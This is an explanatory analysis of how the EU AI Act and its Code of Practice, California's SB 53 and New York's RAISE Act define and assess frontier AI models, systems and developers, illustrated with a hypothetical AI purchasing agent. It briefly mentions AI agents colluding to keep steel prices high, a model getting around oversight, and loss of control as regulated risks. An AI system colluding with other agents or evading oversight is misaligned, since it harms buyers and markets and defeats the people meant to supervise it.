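# What the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act assess: the model, the system or the developer

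## What does it mean to ask which unit a law assesses?

Several governments have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and each law requires someone to assess the risk of a particular thing, called the unit of assessment. This unit may be a trained model, a product that contains the model, the model's developer, or a whole market in which many such products interact. The choice matters because assessing one unit can miss a danger that is present in another. For example, a model that behaves well in a laboratory test may behave differently once a customer has given it a bank account and a list of suppliers.

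The European Union, California and New York have each had to choose which unit to assess. The EU's AI Act is a broad regulation with a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet that chapter's duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to companies that train the largest models.

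| Regime | Legal force | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding regulation | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act | Published July 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Binding statute; penalties up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
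| New York, RAISE Act | Binding statute; penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | In force from 1 January 2027 |

California came first among the states when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. That version moved the law closer to California's and aligned some key definitions, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

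As of early December 2026, the EU and Californian rules apply, and New York's will apply within weeks. New York's new oversight office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The White House opposes laws of this kind, and President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Illinois has nonetheless enacted a frontier law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's and New York's.

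### One model and a purchasing agent

Suppose a company trains a very large language model and sells access to it through a programming interface, which lets customers' software send text to the model and receive its answers. One customer, a software firm, uses this access to build a purchasing agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps and can act as well as write. Manufacturers use the agent to buy steel or packaging. It requests quotes, negotiates and places orders. It deals with sales agents that suppliers have built on models from rival developers.

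The **model** here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that were set by training, and the architecture that determines how they turn an input into an output. Its **developer** is the company that trained it. The developer may offer several **model versions**, perhaps one with extra training on negotiation (fine-tuning) and another with looser safeguards for vetted customers. The purchasing agent is an **AI system**, which contains the model along with the software firm's written instructions, a supplier database, a memory of past deals and a tool for making payments.

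**Deployment** means putting something into use. In this example it happens twice, first when the developer opens its interface and again when the software firm's agent starts buying. The two US statutes define deployment by the first event, so it is complete before the agent places an order. Under them, a developer deploys a frontier model by letting an outside party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software.

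Suppose the agents on both sides drift into a pattern of bargaining that pushes up the price of steel everywhere. Only a study of the market would reliably find the problem. Testers who questioned the model alone would probably miss it. Testers who ran the complete purchasing agent, including its payment tool, would learn more, but they would still need the suppliers' agents, which belong to other companies.

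### Four jobs a unit can do

A law has to specify what triggers its coverage, who bears its duties, what it assesses and, if it requires incident reports, what those reports are about. A legislature can use different units for these four purposes, as New York's did in the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

The law's coverage begins with a general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of compute. How much of the law applies then depends on the company's size, since the heavier duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Before the amendment, the bill instead sorted companies by whether they had spent $100 million on compute, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes. The amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test, but the same kind of party still bears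 the duties.

That party is the developer. The software firm behind the purchasing agent has no duties under the New York statute as long as it only buys access to the model, no matter how many orders its agent places.

The developer's assessments do not all examine the same unit. Its published framework must explain how it judges whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also cover the risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and here the unit is a use of the model in a particular setting. The public transparency report has a narrower unit, since it is required for each new model or "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

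Incident reports cover events, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control of a frontier model or by theft of its parameters. The developer has 72 hours to report, and the statute lists what the reporting form must include: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The list doesn't include the product in which the model was running or any other company's model that was involved. If the purchasing agent caused a reportable disaster, those facts would have to go in the short description.

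Judging by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, SB 53 divides the four jobs in almost the same words as the RAISE Act, though it allows 15 days for most incident reports. In New York, therefore, a model triggers the law, but the duties fall on its developer. The drafters seem to have confused the two once, because a daily penalty in the RAISE Act applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but the act defines only "large frontier developer", not "large frontier model".

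The EU, by contrast, has separate rules for models and for applications. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a company providing a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents the model causes. The second set of rules covers AI used for certain purposes, for instance in critical infrastructure or in decisions on access to education. The software firm could therefore have its own duties in the EU if its agent fell into a category covered by this second set.

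### Why the trigger is training compute

All three laws pick out models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 4.5 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk and below the 10^26 that makes a "frontier model" in California and New York.

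Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for capability, and Caputo explains why it appealed to them. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which show that a model's error in predicting text falls at a steady, predictable rate as compute and data grow. Lower error is associated with better performance on many practical tasks, so a regulator could roughly estimate a model's capability before anyone trained it. Large training runs also need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which outsiders can track. Only a few rich companies can pay for these runs, so the regulatory burden falls on firms that can bear it.

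California wrote similar considerations into SB 53. Each year its Department of Technology must advise on whether to update the law's definitions, considering among other things whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because only the developer knows exactly how much it used.

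Caputo worries that capability has sources other than training compute. "Reasoning" models improve their answers by computing for longer when used, and a count of training operations does not obviously include that work. The US statutes do count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards the total, which partly addresses this. Caputo was writing in early 2025, amid reports that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. Models have improved greatly since then, but the objection still holds because it concerns how capability is measured.

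More simply, training compute also leaves out everything the software firm added to the model. A purchasing agent that can spend a million dollars without asking anyone and one that only drafts polite emails may run on the same model, in which case their training compute is identical.

### Where the model ends

All of this assumes that we can say where a model ends and a system begins. Caputo thought the EU's choice of the word "model" was reasonable when legislators drafted the Act, but was already a liability by 2025, as systems and agents were becoming sources of risk in their own right. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to locate the boundary.

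To gather definitions, they manually searched laws, standards and policy documents, mainly from the EU, the United States and China, and found more than 80. They also systematically searched three academic databases for English-language papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. That search returned 896 papers, of which 37 remained after screening.

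Definitions of systems were about twice as common as definitions of models, 83 against 43. Many official definitions derive from a few sources, chiefly a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and a series of documents from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the world outside the system. In a purchasing agent, the model would predict how a supplier will react to an offer, and a separate "operational logic" would choose which offer to make. In 2022 the OECD merged the two for simplicity. Its 2024 text used "model" in several senses, including the component that does the choosing. A modern language model both predicts and chooses, so the older distinction no longer fits it well.

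The OECD expressly left liability aside when it wrote its definition of an AI system. The EU then adopted much of the wording in a law whose purpose is to allocate duties. The US statutes confuse the terms further by defining an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is very nearly the OECD's definition of an AI *system*. Companies also use the terms inconsistently, as Sun and colleagues point out. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters that belong to the product. Both US statutes let developers publish the transparency report in either kind of card.

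For present-day neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose that a model is its "trained parameters and their architecture". A system consists of one or more models, an interface that receives inputs from an environment and returns outputs to it, and the configuration that holds these and any other parts together. To classify an element, one asks whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters.

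Most parts of the purchasing agent are easy to classify under this test. The supplier database and the software firm's instructions are outside the model. If the firm fine-tunes the model by attaching a small set of extra trained parameters (an adapter), the adapter counts as part of the model, because it adjusts the model's parameters and has no use alone. Safety filters are harder to classify. Some are plain rules and others are trained, and Sun and colleagues put the trained ones inside the model "in some cases". But they also say that trained parts form a single model when they work together on one inference and cannot do that work separately. A filter that checks finished answers can often run by itself, so it looks more like a second model in the same system.

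The boundary between model and system can matter in a criminal trial. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The defendants argued that the capacity for sexual content was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. The court looked instead at how they had changed the model's instructions, set its safety constraints and designed the interaction. Sun and colleagues reach the same result with their definitions, since the developers had changed the system's behaviour without changing the model. The definitions help a court separate what the model could do from what the developers got it to do, but they do not settle who is liable.

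Sun and colleagues leave some boundaries undefined, such as whether the tools an agent can call are part of the system. But they class agents as systems, so the purchasing agent is a system. The suppliers' agents are systems too, each with its own model and owner. For the purchasing agent, they are part of the environment from which it receives inputs and to which it sends outputs. A law that adopted both definitions would have terms for the model and the agent, but it would still need one for the bargaining between agents.

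## When does the EU class a model as a systemic risk, and do reach and tools count?

The EU's heaviest duties on models apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. If the model behind the purchasing agent belongs to this class, its developer (the "provider" in the Act) must assess and reduce its systemic risks. If not, the provider's main duties are to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A model can enter the class through its capabilities, or because the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it. Users, autonomy and tools matter mostly when the Commission decides whether to designate a model.

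### Three definitions

Both routes rest on three definitions in Article 3 of the Act. Under point 63, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", handle many tasks and be capable of being built into many downstream systems. A company cannot easily measure any of this, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech passes the test because it produces text, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well.

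The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, and the Commission expects it to rise over time. A model could in principle drop out of the class only because other models improved. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises this as a "moving target problem", because the older model's risks and uses may not have changed.

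Under point 65, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies between the model's provider and the people who use the finished products. Reach is therefore one possible reason for the significant impact, but the risk must always be specific to high-impact capabilities.

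### When training compute puts a model in the class

Article 51 classes a model as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission should judge with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total.

Suppose that the model behind the purchasing agent has 200 billion parameters and that its developer plans to train it on 10 trillion tokens. The guidelines use the rule of thumb from the previous section, with P for parameters and D for training tokens:

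C ≈ 6 × P × D = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

At 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the model would be a fifth above the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens, the result would be 9.6 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The guidelines allow an error of 30% in either direction, so the true figure behind a reported 1.2 × 10^25 could be anywhere between 0.84 × 10^25 and 1.56 × 10^25. Near the threshold, the classification may depend on how a company's engineers choose to estimate compute.

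The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Providers can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. On the figures the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, with 50% achieved), 10,000 chips would need about four weeks to perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

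The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so the provider has to count more than one training run. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Counts towards the threshold | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
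| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training every model whose weights the provider merges into the new one | Training the parent model in distillation |
| Training any existing weights that serve as a starting point | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
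| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

These rules can change the result in a close case. Suppose the developer chooses the 8-trillion-token plan, but gets part of the text by having a model of the same size write 2 trillion tokens and keeping the best tenth. Writing text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so this step adds about 8 × 10^23 operations. That raises the total from 9.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, which puts the model over the threshold, mainly because of text that the developer discarded. Operations are also added together when models are merged, so merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each would yield a model with 1.2 × 10^25.

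Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger parent, has the opposite effect. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold, even if the student inherits much of what its parent can do. The compute used to generate private training text with the parent would presumably count toward the student's total as synthetic data, but the compute used to train the parent would not.

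A student that matched the most advanced models would still belong to the class, because the capability condition applies whatever the compute. Under the guidelines, its provider would have the full duties from the moment the model met that condition. But the guidelines also say that a provider currently has to notify the Commission only when its model crosses the compute threshold or when the provider makes a large enough modification to a model with high-impact capabilities. Article 52 is broader and requires notification whenever a model meets the capability condition. On the Commission's narrower reading, the provider of a very capable student could have all the duties of the class without having to tell the Commission that its model belonged there.

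Caputo expected something like this in early 2025, predicting that the compute threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" suggests because it gives officials a cutoff. Without one, they would have to decide which of many models to evaluate, and would tend to rely on their existing knowledge of who the leading companies are.

### How a provider can contest the classification

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, they should notify the Commission then, even though the model has not been trained yet.

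Under Article 52, the provider may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model, contrary to the presumption, isn't among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The guidelines also advise the provider to describe the model's architecture, training data, context length (how much text the model can take in at once) and expected tool use. Tools therefore matter somewhat here too, as evidence of what the model can do.

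The Commission then assesses whether these arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and it considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The provider of the 200-billion-parameter model, which used 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations in training, would have a better chance of rebutting the presumption than the provider of a model trained with ten times as much compute. Its case would be stronger still if many rival models clearly outperformed its own.

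The provider's duties continue while it contests the classification. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision and hear the provider. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider, who must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially. Article 52 ties this procedure to the notification and has no express procedure for a provider whose model was among the most advanced at the time of notification but has since fallen behind.

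A provider might instead admit that its model is highly capable but argue that safeguards make it safe, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, or strictly checking customers. The guidelines rule out this argument, whether the safeguards are planned or already in place. In the Commission's view, the model still poses systemic risks that the provider must continuously assess and reduce, and the safeguards are part of how it does so. Accepting the argument would be close to circular, because a provider that escaped the class thanks to its safeguards would no longer have a duty under these rules to maintain them.

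*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* instead treats high-impact capabilities as necessary but not sufficient, so a model with near-perfect guardrails and no real systemic risk would fall outside the class. Article 52 gives this view some support, since it allows arguments about the model's risks "due to its specific characteristics" and does not confine them to capabilities. Whether a safeguard counts then depends largely on whether it is a characteristic of the model. Under Sun and colleagues' proposed definition, refusal training would be one because it changes the parameters, but a separate filter usually would not. The Commission disregards both kinds of safeguard.

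### What the Commission weighs when it designates a model

Under the second route, the Commission may designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of models covered by the first route. It can do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise on the Act. Annex XIII lists the criteria. Several describe how the developer built the model: its parameters, data, compute, and types of input and output. The others relate more closely to how people use it.

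- Point (e) covers benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to".
- Point (f) is the model's impact on the internal market due to its reach, which the annex presumes at "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union".
- Point (g) is simply "the number of registered end-users", with no threshold.

The annex does not define autonomy or scalability. In the purchasing example, autonomy might mean how many steps the model can take without a person's approval, and scalability might mean how easily a customer can run thousands of copies at once. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions about agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, so affordances count, at least in principle.

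A model doesn't have one fixed set of tools. The software firm's agent can make payments, while another customer may use the same model only to summarise emails. Annex XIII leaves open whether the Commission should consider only the tools the provider supplies, such as web search, or also those that customers attach. In either case, the designation would apply to the model, and the extra duties would fall on its provider, not on the software firm that added the payment tool.

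The business-user criterion has a similar problem. A developer that sells access through an interface knows how many companies have registered, and a popular service could pass 10,000 quickly. But the software firm may count as a single business user even if thousands of manufacturers rely on its agent. If the developer lets anyone download the model's weights, there may be no register of users. Passing 10,000 also creates a presumption only about the model's effect on the market, so the Commission still has to decide whether that effect, together with the other criteria, is equivalent to high-impact capabilities.

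When the Commission designates a model, the provider's duties begin once the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If the request fails, it must wait another six months to ask again. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. In that case the duties apply from when the model met the capability condition, and the provider may face a fine.

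The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk only if the model is general-purpose. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined ESM3, a family of models that design proteins and predict their structure. Without running experiments, they judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including designing and weaponising an agent. Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant input or output, but ESM3 fails the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model because it produces no human language, images or video. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it.

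They also report that the smallest version, which anyone can download, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train. That figure looks wrong, because the 6PD formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. The larger number probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the small version is also below the 10^23 threshold, which puts it even further outside the rules than they thought.

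### Could wide reach be enough?

Most purchasing software in Europe could come to use an older, cheaper model that is not especially capable and was trained with far less than 10^25 operations. If an ambiguous notice from a chemical supplier then led every copy to cancel the same order, water companies across the continent would run short of chlorine. The danger would come from how many companies depend on one model, and testing its most advanced capabilities would be unlikely to reveal it.

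The wording on designation suggests that the European Commission could designate a model based on its reach alone. Article 51 refers to capabilities "or" an impact, and including impact would add little if every designated model also needed frontier capabilities. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a large effect on the EU market through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The Commission has also written in a Q&A that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding", where scaffolding is the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools.

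The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) counts against this, because it ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 contains the same tension, because the sentence that offers reach as an alternative begins with the statement that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Recitals help to interpret the articles but cannot override them.

What counts as a systemic risk depends heavily on the meaning of "specific to", and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* sets out three readings. The strictest would require a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, to exist only in the most advanced models. Hardly anything would qualify, since older models pose most of the same kinds of risk to some degree. A more moderate reading compares levels of risk. Help with biological weapons would then be systemic if the most advanced models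 made an attack much more likely or more severe than older ones did. The broadest reading would include any risk that arises from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if older models can do it too.

The paper favours a more open definition but concludes that the moderate reading fits the law best. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which suggests that risk is a matter of degree. It also measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and compute, which would make little sense if writing text counted as such a capability. On the moderate reading, the chlorine shortage is probably not a systemic risk, because a more advanced model in the same position could cause it just as easily.

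The Act therefore probably allows the Commission to designate a model mainly for its reach, but it is less clear what the designation would achieve. The provider would have to report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It would also have to assess "systemic risks", but might reasonably reply that a model with unremarkable capabilities has none by definition. Only the Court of Justice can settle this.

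### Designations and decisions up to December 2026

The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on contested classifications since August 2025. Its powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines took effect a year later, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

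As of early December 2026, public reporting does not make clear whether the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII or ruled on a contested notification. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models classed as a systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. The list would not show which providers had successfully contested their classification, because their models would not be on it. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of the new enforcement powers concerns incidents at AI laboratories.

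The rules have changed little. The Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold, or add benchmarks, through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Article 51 as in force on 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25, and that summer's wider amendments to the Act did not change it. The list of Commission guidelines in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which runs to 20 July 2026, includes the July 2025 guidelines but no revision of them.

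In August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, rather than under the AI Act. ChatGPT had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). The DSA imposes its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of how advanced their technology is. Reach is therefore enough under the DSA, and the law covers the whole service, of which the model is one part.

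Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, when a very large platform or search engine contains a general-purpose model, its risk management under the Digital Services Act should generally also satisfy the AI Act's corresponding duties. The exception is a significant systemic risk that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

### The negotiators' complaint

The uncertainty over reach had already caused a political dispute while independent experts were drafting the Code of Practice. In March 2025, eight of the AI Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, objecting that the latest draft made it voluntary for providers to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The eight included Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the EU's governments during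 Spain's Council presidency.

In their view, the drafters had confused two steps. Capabilities or reach determine which models enter the class, but the provider of a model in the class must then assess all the large-scale risks it poses, including those that have little to do with advanced capabilities. Suppose the purchasing model systematically ranks small foreign suppliers below large domestic ones. On the negotiators' account, a provider in the class would have to examine this possible discrimination, whereas the draft would have made doing so optional.

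Under their approach, designating a model for its reach would have some practical effect, because the provider would have to study the harms that wide use makes likely. But the letter does not address the words in Article 3(65) that tie systemic risks to high-impact capabilities. The negotiators had agreed to those words themselves, so the confusion they found in the draft came partly from the Act. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* reaches much the same conclusion and recommends amending the Act so that one provision specifies which models it covers and another defines systemic risk.

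The final Code partly reflects the negotiators' position. It names fundamental rights among the types of risk that providers must consider when they identify systemic risks, so considering them is no longer purely optional. But it lists only four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Any other risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities to count as systemic. A provider that found its model ranking small suppliers unfairly would have to consider the problem, but could then conclude that the risk is not systemic because older models do the same.

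## Does the EU Code of Practice look beyond the model?

Under Article 55(1) of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks come from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

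The second duty is the widest. People nearly always use a model inside some system, so a provider that assesses the risks of use has to consider systems to some extent. Article 55 does not specify how far the provider must go or mention other companies' models. The detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the four duties into ten commitments.

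Under its recital (b), the chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But the assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, other software that may contain the model, and the computing resources available when the model runs. The reason given is that all of these influence the model's effects, for instance by making its safeguards less effective. The provider is therefore still assessing the model, and studies the surroundings to learn what the model will do in them.

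The commitments follow this approach fairly closely for systems built on the model, but they cover interactions between different companies' models in much less detail.

### The order of the assessment

A provider that has signed the Code (a signatory) must carry out a full risk assessment at least before it places a model on the market. It starts by identifying systemic risks. For every model in the class, it must include the four risks that the Code specifies, among them cyber offence and loss of control. It must also compile its own list of other possible harms to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, drawing on a set of examples that includes economic security, discrimination and risks to critical infrastructure. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk on that list and keeps those that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

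The provider next analyses each risk that remains. It tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. Finally, it decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards or restrict the model, then repeat the assessment before going ahead.

Because risk identification comes first, developers don't have to test later for risks they exclude at that step. Most of the Code's demanding provisions on integration apply only to the risks that remain.

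### Integration into systems

The most important provision on integration is Appendix 3.2, which concerns "elicitation", or getting a model to show everything it can do. A model may look harmless in a test if it lacks the tools or instructions that would reveal its abilities. Signatories must therefore "match the expected use context" of the model when they evaluate it, for example by giving it equivalent scaffolding or access to tools.

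The provider learns about this context from any integration it has planned or considered for the model. It also learns from current uses of similar models, if it knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model. For example, a developer that sells access to its model may have no plans to build a purchasing agent. If it knows that customers build such agents on similar models, and can't exclude that use of its own, it still has to test its model with something like a payment tool and a supplier database.

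However, the provider need not test the software firm's actual product, because an equivalent set-up is enough. If that firm has made a mistake in the screen where managers approve large payments, the provider probably won't discover it. The provider also only has to match integrations it knows about. Measure 3.1 requires it to look for information relevant to each systemic risk, and lists market analyses and expert interviews as possible methods, but does not require it to survey customers' products.

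Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor the model after release. If they provide or deploy systems that contain their own model, they must monitor the model as part of those systems. For systems that other companies build, the Code lists methods such as collecting feedback from users, watching public forums for patterns of use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories must consider these methods but can choose among them.

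Two more provisions concern documentation. Measure 7.3 requires the provider to explain its assumptions and uncertainties about how others will use the model and integrate it into systems. This explanation goes in the Model Report, which the provider sends to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models). Measure 10.1 requires the provider to keep a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, including how the software components feed into one another. It must give this to the AI Office on request, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". Material changes in integration can also be grounds for updating the Model Report.

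The Code encourages providers to fill gaps in their knowledge by cooperating with the companies that license, modify or build on their models. Recital (e) mentions agreements to share information about risks but doesn't oblige anyone to make one. The software firm is only a customer and hasn't signed one.

### Interaction with other models

The Code refers to interaction mostly in Appendix 1.3, which lists potential sources of systemic risk. The appendix sorts these into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do), and a third group that mixes affordances with features of the setting.

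Two propensities directly concern other models: "colluding" with other AI models or systems, and mis-coordination or conflict with them. The Code defines none of these terms, but examples from the steel market could illustrate the difference. AI sales agents that learn to keep prices high together are colluding. Purchasing agents that all switch to the same mill on the same morning and exhaust its stock have failed to coordinate. Two agents that keep cancelling each other's orders are in conflict.

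The third group also lists, as separate sources, interactions with other AI models or systems and access to tools, "including other AI models/systems". If the purchasing agent calls a second model to translate contracts, the second model is a tool, and Appendix 3.2 requires evaluations to match the expected tools. The integration duty therefore covers interactions that a system's builder sets up on purpose. It fits less well when the agent negotiates with a stranger's model.

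The same group includes the number of business users and end-users. Unlike the designation criteria in Annex XIII, this entry expressly includes people who use a system that contains the model. It would therefore include the thousands of manufacturers behind the software firm's single account, so the provider should consider them when it looks for systemic risks. Wide reach and the potential for chain reactions are also "contributing characteristics" of a systemic risk, but they are not enough without the essential characteristics, which repeat the Act's definition and its link to high-impact capabilities.

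Outside the appendix, Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safety mitigations. The seventh is "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identifiers, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring tools. A purchasing agent could carry an identifier so that a supplier's agent could identify the model behind it. Signatories must adopt appropriate mitigations, but they don't have to adopt this one.

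The table sorts these provisions by how much they demand. "Firm" here means firm for a company that has chosen to sign.

| Provision | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recital (b) | Foreseeable system architecture, surrounding software and computing resources | Guide to interpretation |
| Appendix 3.2 | Evaluations that match expected scaffolding and tools | Firm duty for each systemic risk identified |
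| Measure 3.5 | Monitoring the model inside the provider's own systems | Firm duty |
| Measure 7.3 | Assumptions about use and integration | Firm duty |
| Measure 10.1 | Description of integrations | Firm duty, limited to what the provider knows |
| Appendix 1.2.2 | Reach and chain reactions | Factor to consider |
| Appendix 1.3.2 | Collusion, mis-coordination and conflict | Factor to consider |
| Appendix 1.3.3 | Other models as tools, interactions, numbers of users | Factor to consider |
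| Measure 5.1(7) | Safe ecosystems of agents | Optional example |

### Must an evaluation ever cover interaction?

Judging by the table, a signatory must assess integration, but no evaluation has to cover interaction, which is only one of many possible sources of risk.

Much of the text supports this. Appendix 1.3 describes its entries as "potential" sources, and Measure 2.1 gives sources as an example of the characteristics a provider should analyse. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects, so a provider could arguably test capabilities but not propensities. The drafters also wrote a firm duty for scaffolding and tools, and could have written one for encounters between agents but did not.

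The case for a stronger reading starts with the Act, which takes precedence over the Code. Article 55(1) requires providers to assess systemic risks "including their sources", and the Code names interaction as a potential source. A provider that had not examined interaction could not easily claim to have assessed the sources of its risks. Recital 110 of the Act also lists "the effects of interaction and tool use" among the matters that need attention. But its examples are control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure, so the phrase may not cover interactions between agents.

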